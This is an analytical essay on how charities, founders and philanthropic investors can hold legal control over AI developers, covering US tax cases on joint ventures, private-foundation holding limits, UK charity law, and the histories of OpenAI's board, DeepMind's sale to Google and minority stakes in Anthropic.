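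The charity argued that the court should look at what the centre did, not who controlled it. Judge Thornton replied that on this reasoning, a body whose main activity was "passive participation" in a for-profit health business could count as charitable. He held that the factors together showed the charity had given up effective control, though no single one was decisive. The Ninth Circuit upheld his decision on the same grounds in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2001).

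### St. David's: strong rights that the charity might never use

St. David's, a charity in Austin, Texas, had a better contract. In 1996 it put all its hospitals into a partnership with Columbia/HCA (later HCA), which had about 180 hospitals nationwide. Each side chose half the board, and every measure needed a majority of each side's directors. The agreement required the manager, an HCA subsidiary, to run the hospitals for the community's benefit. St. David's could dismiss the chief executive on its own. It could also end the management contract if the manager put St. David's tax exemption at risk, and in some circumstances it could dissolve the partnership.

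St. David's lost its tax exemption after an IRS audit, paid the tax, sued for a refund and won without a trial. On appeal, Judge Garza (2003), in *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America*, agreed that the hospitals did important charitable work but found real doubt about who controlled them. He wrote that courts presume a venture substantially serves the for-profit partner's interests if that partner has formal or effective control, and presume it does not if the charity keeps control.

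Garza examined whether St. David's would actually use its rights. It was unlikely to sue each time the manager made a decision it disliked. The chief executive had failed to produce a required annual report on charity care, and St. David's did not claim to have punished him. Its right to dissolve the partnership apparently applied only after a change in the law, and a non-compete clause would then have kept both partners out of Austin for two years. HCA had little reason to take the threat of dissolution seriously, because it would have lost only one city, while St. David's worked nowhere else and would in effect have ceased to exist.

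The appeals court sent the case back for trial without deciding whether St. David's had lost its exemption. In March 2004 a jury found that St. David's had not given up control, as Mondaq's *Court Decision and IRS Revenue Ruling Provide Additional Support* reports. So a charity can keep its exemption with half the votes. But a jury's verdict doesn't bind later courts, and Garza's doubts remain the better guide for anyone drafting an agreement.

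### The rule, and the exception for small ventures

The IRS treats the activities of a partnership, or of an LLC taxed as one, as the activities of each partner. If those activities are a substantial part of a charity's work, the venture must further a charitable purpose. The charity must also be able to put that purpose first, so that its partners' private benefit is only incidental.

Control matters less when the venture is a small part of what the charity does. In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2004-51* (2004), a university and a video company each own half of an LLC that trains schoolteachers, and each chooses three of its six directors. The university alone approves the curriculum, materials and instructors, while the company alone chooses the locations and camera crews. The LLC does not affect the university's tax exemption because it is an insubstantial part of the university's work, though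 the IRS gave no percentage for "insubstantial". The university's share of the income is also tax-free, because the seminars contribute importantly to its teaching and it controls their content. An AI charity might ask for similar control over safety testing and leave sales to its partner.

The charity with $20 million in the data centre partnership has a harder problem if the partnership is its only activity. As a limited partner it could veto leases, but Redlands also had vetoes and was still denied tax exemption. The charity could not make the partnership reserve computing for safety researchers or replace a careless manager, so its exemption would be in doubt. If it became the general partner, it could do both, but it could owe another $150 million.

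A charity can avoid this choice by managing an LLC or by owning the general partner through a subsidiary. Either way, it needs a partner willing to give up control, and it may have little bargaining power. Garza observed that St. David's needed the money to survive, while HCA only wanted to enter a new market. A charity that joins an AI venture because it can't afford computing on its own would be in a similar position.

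A venture taxed as a corporation avoids the problem, because the IRS does not normally treat a corporation's activities as its shareholders' own. A charity can then hold a passive stake without failing the test in the hospital cases, as long as it does enough charitable work elsewhere, such as making grants. But a charity that depends on income from its shares will often be a private foundation, and Congress limits what private foundations can own. In its 1998 ruling, the IRS let the successful charity avoid that status only while its main activity was still providing hospital care through the LLC.

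### Limits on private foundations

A private foundation is, roughly, a charity that gets its money from one family, one company or its own investments rather than from the wider public. Section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code caps its stake in a business at 20% of the votes, minus whatever its insiders hold. Insiders include its large donors, its managers, their close relatives and companies they largely own. The combined limit rises to 35% if the foundation shows the IRS that someone outside this group has effective control of the business. For a partnership, the same percentages apply to shares of the profits.

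A stake of up to 2% of both the votes and the total share value is allowed however much the insiders own. The cap also does not cover companies that get at least 95% of their income from passive sources, such as dividends and interest, or businesses functionally related to the foundation's charitable work. A foundation might argue that a company building safer AI is functionally related, though the argument would be weaker if the company mostly sold ordinary office software. Since 2018, a foundation may own all of a company's voting shares under strict conditions, including that it bought none of them.

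Treasury regulations measure votes by the power to elect directors. The hypothetical foundation has 5% of a company's shares and a special share that lets it elect three of the five directors, which counts as 60% of the votes. It also has 5 of the 60 ordinary votes that elect the other two directors, which adds 3.3%. The total of 63.3% is more than three times the cap, so an American private foundation normally could not hold that stake. A contractual veto over product releases probably doesn't count, because it gives no power to elect directors.

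#### A stake that grows from 2% to 25%

Suppose a foundation owns 2 million of an AI start-up's 100 million shares. Each share has one vote and is worth $10, and the foundation's insiders own none. At 2%, the foundation doesn't have to do anything. Above that, it must also track its insiders' purchases, and it can own up to 20 million shares. If it reaches 25 million, it has 5 million too many, worth $50 million. Its obligations then depend on how it passed the limit.

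| How the foundation passed 20% | What it must do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| It knowingly bought the shares | Pay a tax of 10% of the excess, here $5 million, and dispose of the excess | The tax is due four and a half months after its tax year ends. If it still holds the excess 90 days after a formal IRS notice, it normally owes a further 200%, here $100 million |
| It received them as a gift or bequest | Dispose of the excess | Within five years; the IRS can allow five more for an unusually large or complex gift |
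| An insider's purchase took the combined holding over the limit | Dispose of the excess | Within 90 days of when it knew, or should have known |

Selling shares to the foundation's main donor wouldn't help, because the donor's shares count towards the same limit and such a sale is generally illegal self-dealing. If the donor already owned 4 million shares, the foundation could keep only 16 million and would have to dispose of 9 million. The foundation also can't sell on condition that the buyer votes for safety, because the regulations treat it as still owning the shares if the sale materially restricts how the buyer can use them.

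The foundation could instead keep its money in the company but give up some voting power by swapping voting shares for non-voting ones. It may hold non-voting shares as long as its insiders have no more than 20% of the votes. It would have to swap 6.25 million shares, not 5 million, because each swap also reduces the total number of votes. That would leave it with 18.75 million of 93.75 million votes, exactly 20%.

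The 35% limit would let the organisation keep all 25 million voting shares, but only if it shows that someone else directs the company. A charity in a hospital joint venture has to prove nearly the opposite, that it has kept control of the venture.

#### Risky investments and business income

Section 4944 of the Code taxes a foundation that makes investments which financially endanger its ability to carry out its purposes. The IRS asks whether the managers used ordinary care and prudence, given the whole portfolio. Putting $20 million into an unproven start-up may be prudent for a foundation with $2 billion but reckless for one with $25 million. The section does not stop a foundation from owning shares in a company whose products it thinks are dangerous. The initial tax is 10% of the amount invested for each year, and managers who knowingly took part can owe tax too.

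Programme-related investments are exempt from both this tax and the cap on holdings. Their primary purpose must be charitable, no significant purpose may be income or growth in value, and they may not serve lobbying or political campaigns. One test is whether an investor interested only in profit would probably accept the same terms. The Treasury's examples from 2016 include buying shares in a drug company's subsidiary so that it develops a vaccine for poor countries and sells it there at an affordable price. A foundation could likewise fund a safety tool that no ordinary investor would pay for. It would find it much harder to justify buying a stake in a leading AI developer at a price venture funds are eager to pay. Even if its real aim were safety, it would have to show that income and growth were not significant purposes.

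All charities, not just foundations, may owe tax on income from a business that is not substantially related to their purposes. The IRS says a charity in a partnership must count its share of such income "whether or not distributed". If the partnership sells computing to anyone who wants it and the charity's share of the profit is $2 million, the charity could owe about $420,000 at the 21% corporate rate, even if it received no cash. A corporation pays its own tax, and a charity usually owes no tax on the dividends unless it borrowed to buy the shares.

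### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the 20% cap, and a British charity doesn't need to control a company to keep its tax reliefs. The law is more about how the trustees use the charity's money. A charity may trade to carry out its purposes, as a school does when it charges fees. If it trades mainly to raise money, it normally has to use a separate company unless the trade is small and poses no significant risk to its assets. A wholly owned trading company can usually reduce its corporation tax to zero by donating its taxable profits to the charity within nine months of the year's end. The trustees must still treat money they put into the company as an investment, and they should not use charitable funds to keep a failing subsidiary in business.

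Since 2016, charities in England and Wales have also had a statutory power to make social investments. These must aim both to further the charity's purposes directly and to bring a financial return, which can be as little as getting some of the money back. Before investing, trustees must consider whether they need advice and be satisfied that the investment is in the charity's interests. An English charity could therefore buy shares in an AI safety company partly for profit, but an American foundation could not make the purchase as a programme-related investment if profit were a significant purpose.

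### Applying the rules to OpenAI

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) examines OpenAI as it was before its 2025 restructuring, when a charity controlled the business through a wholly owned LLC. The LLC was the general partner of a limited partnership and managed the operating company, in which Microsoft had a minority stake.

The three scholars argue that the 2004 ruling bound neither business, because one was a limited partnership, not an LLC, and the other had chosen to be taxed as a corporation. Their argument is convincing for the corporation but seems weaker for the partnership, since the IRS wrote its test for partnerships in general and included LLCs among them. Whether the ruling applied made little practical difference, because the charity had kept legal control and the presumption in St. David's would favour it. According to the charity's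 tax return, the partnership agreement also put the charity's purposes ahead of profit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Example Is Lesson for Nonprofit Tandem Entity Formation* likewise presumes that OpenAI chose this management structure to protect the exemption.

OpenAI's charity had legal control, but that did not settle who was in charge. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within days after almost all the staff threatened to leave. Aprill and colleagues write that he seemed to have gathered so much power that he, not the board, was in charge. Garza considered effective as well as formal control, so under his approach these events might have counted against OpenAI's exemption.

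Even so, the exemption is a poor tool for enforcing safety. The same scholars point out that the IRS generally cares whether a charity serves some valid charitable purpose, not whether it keeps to the one in its charter. OpenAI's charity could change its purpose and report the change on its annual return, and the IRS would be unlikely to object as long as the new purpose was charitable. Protecting the original purpose therefore falls mainly to state attorneys general.

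After the restructuring, some commentators suggested that the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had become a private foundation. If so, the cap on private foundations' holdings would be a serious problem, since the Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation, according to Not For Private Gain's *November Update*. Aprill replies in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity. That status also exempts it from the rule that private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets each year, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes.

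## DeepMind and Google: safety promises without a stake

When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders asked for safety terms as part of the deal, and by several accounts they got them. But they sold all the shares, so they kept no stake that let them choose a director or veto a decision. They had to rely on Google's promises and on whatever they could later persuade Google to add. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, can still appoint the directors of OpenAI's business.

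### The 2014 sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things a human mind can. The work needed money and computing power long before there was anything to sell. In a passage from Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sir Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis recalls that he was fed up with justifying the work to investors and decided to get the computers he needed from Google.

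*Book review*, a LessWrong forum review of the biography, says that Facebook had offered more than Google and describes Suleyman's push for a safety board. Google itself confirmed the purchase, according to Hustad's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. The evidence for the ethics board is weaker. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) cites two unnamed people familiar with the deal for its report that Google had agreed to create the board and was paying more than $500 million.

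According to the technology site 9to5Google, *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, reported in 2019 that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement reportedly prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Futurism, summarising the same article, adds that Hassabis and his original team, not Google, controlled the board. The claim that the agreement exists rests on one unnamed source, and neither company has published the text.

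Even if this description is accurate, the agreement would have done little to restrict ordinary product releases. The board's control over the technology began only with AGI, and researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI. Google could sell a chatbot to anyone and reasonably maintain that AGI did not exist yet.

The agreement's value also depended on who could enforce it. If the only parties were DeepMind and Google, Google controlled both sides of the agreement after the sale. As the sole shareholder, it could replace DeepMind's directors with people who would agree to change the contract. The founders could have sued to enforce it themselves only if they had signed in their own names or if the contract gave them enforcement rights as third parties.

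### What the ethics board did

Google and DeepMind declined to say who sat on the board. Mallaby describes one meeting, at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended. *Book review* quotes a passage in which the two men listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis by helping to start a competitor, OpenAI. This is Mallaby's account of how Hassabis saw it, and Musk and Hoffman may remember it differently. It points to a practical problem with outside review of AI labs, since the people who know enough to judge a lab's work often have reasons to compete with it.

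No published account appears to describe the board stopping or delaying a project. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that by 2021 an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. It is unclear whether this was the 2014 board with new members or a different body, but either could hardly act as an independent check on Google.

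DeepMind did run one review body in public, a panel of independent reviewers that it brought in to examine its health business when it began working with British hospitals. The University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, a favourable account by one of the people involved, describes the panel as an ambitious attempt to go beyond what the law required. The panel published yearly reports, so outsiders could at least read its criticisms. But it had no right to continue, and it ended after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb the health business.

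### The attempts at independence

Hassabis and Suleyman also tried to get DeepMind back out of Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), citing Mallaby and his book, reports that they recruited Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-out, and that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. The report of Hoffman's pledge therefore comes from a named author, whereas the Journal's account of the talks relied largely on unnamed people.

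Singh reports that the options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofits use. A partial spin-out would have left Google with some of the shares, so DeepMind's independence would have depended on the voting rights attached to them. Another option was a company limited by guarantee, which has no shares, so Google would have needed a contract, probably a licence, to keep using DeepMind's research. According to the Journal's sources, the founders thought a single company shouldn't control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

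Such a company still needs directors, and much would have depended on how the two sides divided the seats. With five seats on a nine-member board that decided by majority, Google would have kept control despite owning no shares. If DeepMind, Google and outsiders had held three seats each, Google would have needed the votes of at least two outsiders to force through a release over DeepMind's objections, and DeepMind would have needed as many to stop one. It would then have mattered a great deal who chose the outsiders and their successors.

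DeepMind also needed Google's money. Its public accounts show that it spent £717 million in 2019 and earned about £266 million, almost all of it from other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet's companies also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed them. At DeepMind's 2019 rate of spending, Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about thirteen months. Any workable plan therefore required Google to keep funding the research, or buying it, while giving up the power to direct it.

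According to Singh, Google called off the talks in April 2021 because it would not accept the degree of independence that DeepMind's managers wanted. Google's position is understandable, since it had bought the whole company, covered years of losses, and was beginning to use the research in its own products. DeepMind's sales to the rest of Alphabet roughly tripled in 2020, when it made its first profit. By then, the founders had little to bargain with except the threat to leave, and they could not take DeepMind's technology with them.

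### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I*, describe the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. In a message to staff, which Google DeepMind published, Hassabis instead emphasised that the changes would speed up progress and help develop more capable systems safely and responsibly.

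The merger plausibly made Google's AI safer. An independent DeepMind might have had excellent rules for models that few people used, while Google Brain built the ones that reached billions. After the merger, DeepMind's safety researchers worked in the unit that made Google's main models, and the two groups no longer competed for the same computers. This fits Hassabis's older hope, described in *Book review*, of managing the danger by putting the best developers on a single team. In 2024 the merged unit published a Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out capabilities that should trigger extra safeguards.

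However, the framework is Google's own policy, and Google can change it. The merger also didn't remove commercial pressure. In April 2025 Fortune reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety report. Outsiders therefore could not use the report to object before the release, though the delay doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor.

### The promise about military use

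The founders' best-known condition concerned weapons. Hassabis has said the acquisition agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes", according to Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Turner worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind until June 2026. The evidence for this detail is the account of Hassabis, who took part in the negotiations, not the contract itself.

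Google's 2018 principles also ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Google dropped both prohibitions in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for AI leadership as a reason, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026).

In April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful governmental purpose. The contract says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes another clause, which gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". In the same article, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI argues that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation.

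Google says it remains committed to the view that AI should not be used for those two purposes without proper human oversight, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. Google also described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract, IBTimes UK reports.

The commentator thezvi, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, calls the affair a cautionary tale, because Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that something like this would not happen. That seems right about the founders' intentions, but it is much less clear whether Google broke a contract. The condition may have expired, or the founders may have agreed to change it. It may also have covered only technology from the original DeepMind, which is difficult to separate from Google's own after the merger. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing the contract, and it is not obvious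 that anyone with a right to sue would want to.

### Who can oppose a release now

Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Some employees saw this as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California, Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reports. Mallaby is more optimistic about Hassabis's role and thinks he has already built frontier AI and now wants to concentrate on its safe use, according to Infobae's *Sebastian Mallaby advirtió que la humanidad atraviesa un momento de peligro* (2026).

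Hassabis can still argue against a release, and Pichai would probably listen. But chairing a business unit carries no legal power of its own, unlike holding a special share. Kavukcuoglu can hold a model back unless Pichai overrules him, and Pichai answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they could change that board. Google DeepMind also has internal safety councils, but employees run them and Google can overrule or abolish them.

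Staff can protest. In 2018 about 4,000 signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google abandoned the work. In 2026 more than 600 signed a letter against classified military work, but Google signed its new contract within hours. Turner had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with alternative contract terms. Turner writes that Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied to him. Google says it was receptive to his ideas. People were still resigning over the contract in October, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Resignations can hurt a company that depends on a few hundred researchers, but those who leave lose any influence they had inside.

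### Would a special share have changed this?

DeepMind's main company is English, and English law would have allowed the founders to keep a special share. Shareholders can normally remove a director by a simple majority, but in *Bushell v Faith* (1970) the House of Lords upheld a company's rule that gave a director extra votes when shareholders voted on removing him. DeepMind's constitution could have protected directors chosen by the special shareholder in the same way, and could have required that shareholder's consent before DeepMind transferred its technology. As in Delaware, Google would then normally have needed the special shareholder's agreement to cancel these rights.

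Such a share would have given the founders in 2014 much of the control they later spent years asking for, and made it harder for Google to take DeepMind's existing technology. But Google could still have cut DeepMind's funding, hired its researchers and built its models at Google Brain, where the share would have given the founders no power.

Who holds the share matters even more. Hassabis led the merged unit in 2023 and co-wrote the change of principles in 2025, so if he had held the share, he would probably have approved both the merger and the change. A purpose trust with independent trustees might have refused, though trustees can also change their minds under pressure. To prevent military use, the founders would have done better to keep the technology in DeepMind and license it to Google under a ban on such use that the trustees could enforce in court. That might have kept DeepMind's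 work out of the Pentagon contract, or at least forced Google to build a substitute.

Google would probably have accepted a narrow veto over military use of DeepMind's technology, since it reportedly promised not to allow such use anyway. It seems much less likely that it would have paid the full price for a company whose board it could not appoint. Google had some reason to be flexible, because Facebook was also interested and $500 million was less than 1% of the $56.5 billion that Hustad says Google had to spend. It has since bought shares in Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the directors. According to Axios, it also plans to invest in Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that its former chief scientist Jeff Dean is starting. But Google doesn't run those companies, and in 2014 it wanted a laboratory of its own. If it had refused the terms, DeepMind's founders might have had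 to sell it a minority stake and keep looking for money elsewhere, which Hassabis was tired of doing.

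## Philanthropic investors with minority stakes

Some donors who worry about AI have bought a small stake in a developer or paid for a seat on its board, unlike DeepMind's founders, who had Google's promises but no shares. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and later led the first large funding round of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Such donors can rarely stop a release on their own, but they hope that the company will listen to them and that any profits will pay for safety research.

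### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit and had no shares to sell. The money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance.

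Open Philanthropy (2017) expected more from this partnership than from the research its money would fund. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two companies best placed to develop transformative AI, and that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

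Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Karnofsky resigned from the board in autumn 2021 because of this conflict of interest. He has since joined Anthropic.

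Loeber thinks the seat was permanent and that Karnofsky chose his own successor, Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, but a reader commented on Loeber's essay that the deal lasted only three years. The reader's account fits later events better. OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment without mentioning any Open Philanthropy right to the seat, and nobody from Open Philanthropy replaced her when she left in November 2023. Karnofsky stayed for more than a year after the grant period ended, probably because the other directors were happy to keep him.

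Little is known about what Karnofsky achieved as a director of OpenAI. Moskovitz has said that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to prove what difference any one director makes. While Karnofsky was on the board, OpenAI adopted a charter that promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI also created its for-profit business and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether its own partnership with OpenAI led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but it doesn't seem to have published an answer.

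Even a seat on the board didn't guarantee advance notice of a release. Toner has said the directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Courthouse News reports that another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board "did not have a high degree of confidence" that it was informed.

Some people criticised the grant from the start. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) argued that the sum meant little to OpenAI, and that the real benefit to OpenAI was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. OpenAI's founding donors had pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later put its total donations at about $130 million, so this grant supplied nearly a quarter of them. That weakens Hoffman's argument, but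 strengthens the argument that the grant helped OpenAI move faster. Moskovitz doubts that it did, because he thinks OpenAI would otherwise have raised commercial money sooner or got more from its other donors.

### Tallinn and Moskovitz at Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. According to Longterm Wiki, which relies on secondary sources, Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a charitable funder, also invested.

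Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He had also hoped to steer the companies, but in a 2023 interview he said he thought that approach had failed. The same year he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anthropic did not pause, and leading its 2021 funding round evidently gave him no power to make it do so.

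Moskovitz seems to have said less about why he invested in Anthropic, though Tallinn has compared Moskovitz's policy to his own. In a 2023 interview with CNBC, Moskovitz called AI a big risk that he spent a lot of time thinking about, according to News 24's *Dustin Moskovitz d’Asana est optimiste sur l’IA mais préoccupé par les risques*. Longterm Wiki puts his stake at between 0.8% and 2.5% of the company and reports that he and Tuna moved $500 million of it into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. If that is right, they can no longer keep the profit on those shares, which removes the personal conflict of interest. An institutional conflict remains, because the vehicle will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

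Luke Muehlhauser, a senior staff member at Open Philanthropy, also sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024, when he stepped down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. That work included funding groups that wanted stricter rules for AI companies. Some commentators thought doing both jobs would have been awkward, although a company that sincerely wanted strict rules should not have objected.

### How FTX's stake changed hands

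The largest early investor with an interest in AI safety was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. In 2022 FTX and its sister firm put $500 million into Anthropic, most of a $580 million round, in exchange for non-voting shares. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said he saw enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 after spending its customers' money, and by early 2024 its stake was a little under 8% of Anthropic.

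A bankrupt company's managers have to raise as much as they can for its creditors, whatever its founder cared about. In February 2024, John Dorsey, a federal bankruptcy judge in Delaware, approved the plan to sell the shares. About two thirds of them sold for $884 million (Fortune, 2025), and the rest brought in roughly $450 million a few months later. The biggest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund.

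CNBC reported at the time that Dario and Daniela Amodei could challenge any proposed buyer but took no part in the talks, and that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. The court and the founders therefore both had a say over who bought the stake. Because the stake carried no votes, its sale didn't affect control of Anthropic. Losing a voting stake of the same size would have been more dangerous, so a charity that wants its votes to stay with sympathetic holders should keep its shares out of reach of its creditors, or negotiate a right for someone it trusts to buy them first.

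### The founders' pledge and the 2026 listing

Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing that its seven co-founders had pledged 80% of their personal equity to charitable causes. The pledge is worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The founders also direct a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and they could give away a great deal of money without giving up that share. However, the filing states that a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in the group that controls the special share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

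Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026. It and its founders had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and it raised another $26 billion privately from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. At that price the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A week later the shares were trading just below $83.

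An early investor now has a public price for its shares and will eventually have a market large enough to sell them in. But big shareholders usually sign lock-up agreements, which bar them from selling for some months after a listing. Bourgi reports in *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO* that the founders sold $1.96 billion worth of shares in the listing itself, about 1.4% of their holdings, and accepted a lock-up on the rest. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027, KSL reports. Until then, charities that expect donations from them bear the risk that the price falls.

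### The argument over owning AI shares

Defenders of these investments say they bring information, goodwill and money, but the case for information looks weak. OpenAI's directors didn't hear about ChatGPT in advance, and a small shareholder normally hears less than a director. Once a company is listed, American rules also stop it from telling favoured investors important news in private unless they agree to keep it confidential, and an investor who knows such news can't legally trade on it. A charity that got early warning of a dangerous release might therefore be unable to speak about it or sell its shares.

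Goodwill is harder to judge because its effects are mostly private. It probably matters most when a company needs the investor. Tallinn's support mattered to Anthropic when it was a start-up raising $124 million. In November 2026 the company raised more than $107 billion, including the private placement, and could have replaced any charity's money within hours.

The argument about money is much stronger. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion, while Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has directed about $7 billion in total since 2014, according to TNW. Not all of the new money will go to AI safety, since many likely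 donors also care about global health and animal welfare. Paper wealth can also disappear. FTX's charitable arm promised large grants in 2022, and after the collapse the bankruptcy estate tried to recover some of what it had paid. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes the commentator Kaufman, who argues that donations of honestly earned Anthropic shares would be safe from such claims even if the AI industry failed.

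Critics reply that safety-minded investors helped to start another competitor in a race they considered dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI are now about level, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up 1,300% on a year earlier. Supporters can point out that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators. According to the filing, however, Anthropic's reasons for the second choice included both safety and wanting the computing power for its research.

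How much an investment speeds up the race depends a lot on its timing. The money in the 2021 and 2022 rounds went to Anthropic itself, before Amazon and Google had committed billions, and plausibly helped the company train its first models sooner. Someone who buys shares on the stock market today pays another shareholder, not Anthropic. The critics therefore have a stronger case against Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX than against a foundation that buys a few listed shares for its endowment.

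The other criticism is that safety funders who own AI shares have a reason to stay quiet. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of leading AI developers increasingly depends on those developers' valuations, because the next large donations to the groups that examine them will come from equity in the same companies. So far there is some evidence against outright silence. Tallinn signed the pause letter while he owned Anthropic shares. In 2024 the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a charity Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored a California safety bill that Anthropic refused to support without amendments. Coefficient Giving's chief executive told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want" AI companies regulating themselves.

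But most of these examples date from when the sums were smaller, and self-censorship is hard to detect, since a researcher who drops a critical report because a future donor works at Anthropic is unlikely to announce it. It would help if funders sold most of their AI shares once they could, and if people with no such shares chose which critics to fund. Selling would give up some possible gains, which matters if one expects AI companies to become far more valuable and safety work to need the money most at that point.

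### A 1% holder opposes a release

Suppose a charity owns about 134 million ordinary shares in Anthropic, 1% of those outstanding, with one vote each. At $83 a share, they are worth $11.1 billion. Anthropic announces that it will release a new model in six weeks, and the charity thinks the model could help people make biological weapons.

The charity has no vote on the release, but at the next annual meeting it can vote on the three directors whom shareholders elect. The founders' share has 50.1% of those votes, so if all the remaining shares are ordinary, the charity has about 0.5%. Even if every other investor joined it, they would have only 49.9% and lose. The other four directors answer to Anthropic's trust, so the charity might do better to write to the trustees, though they don't have to reply.

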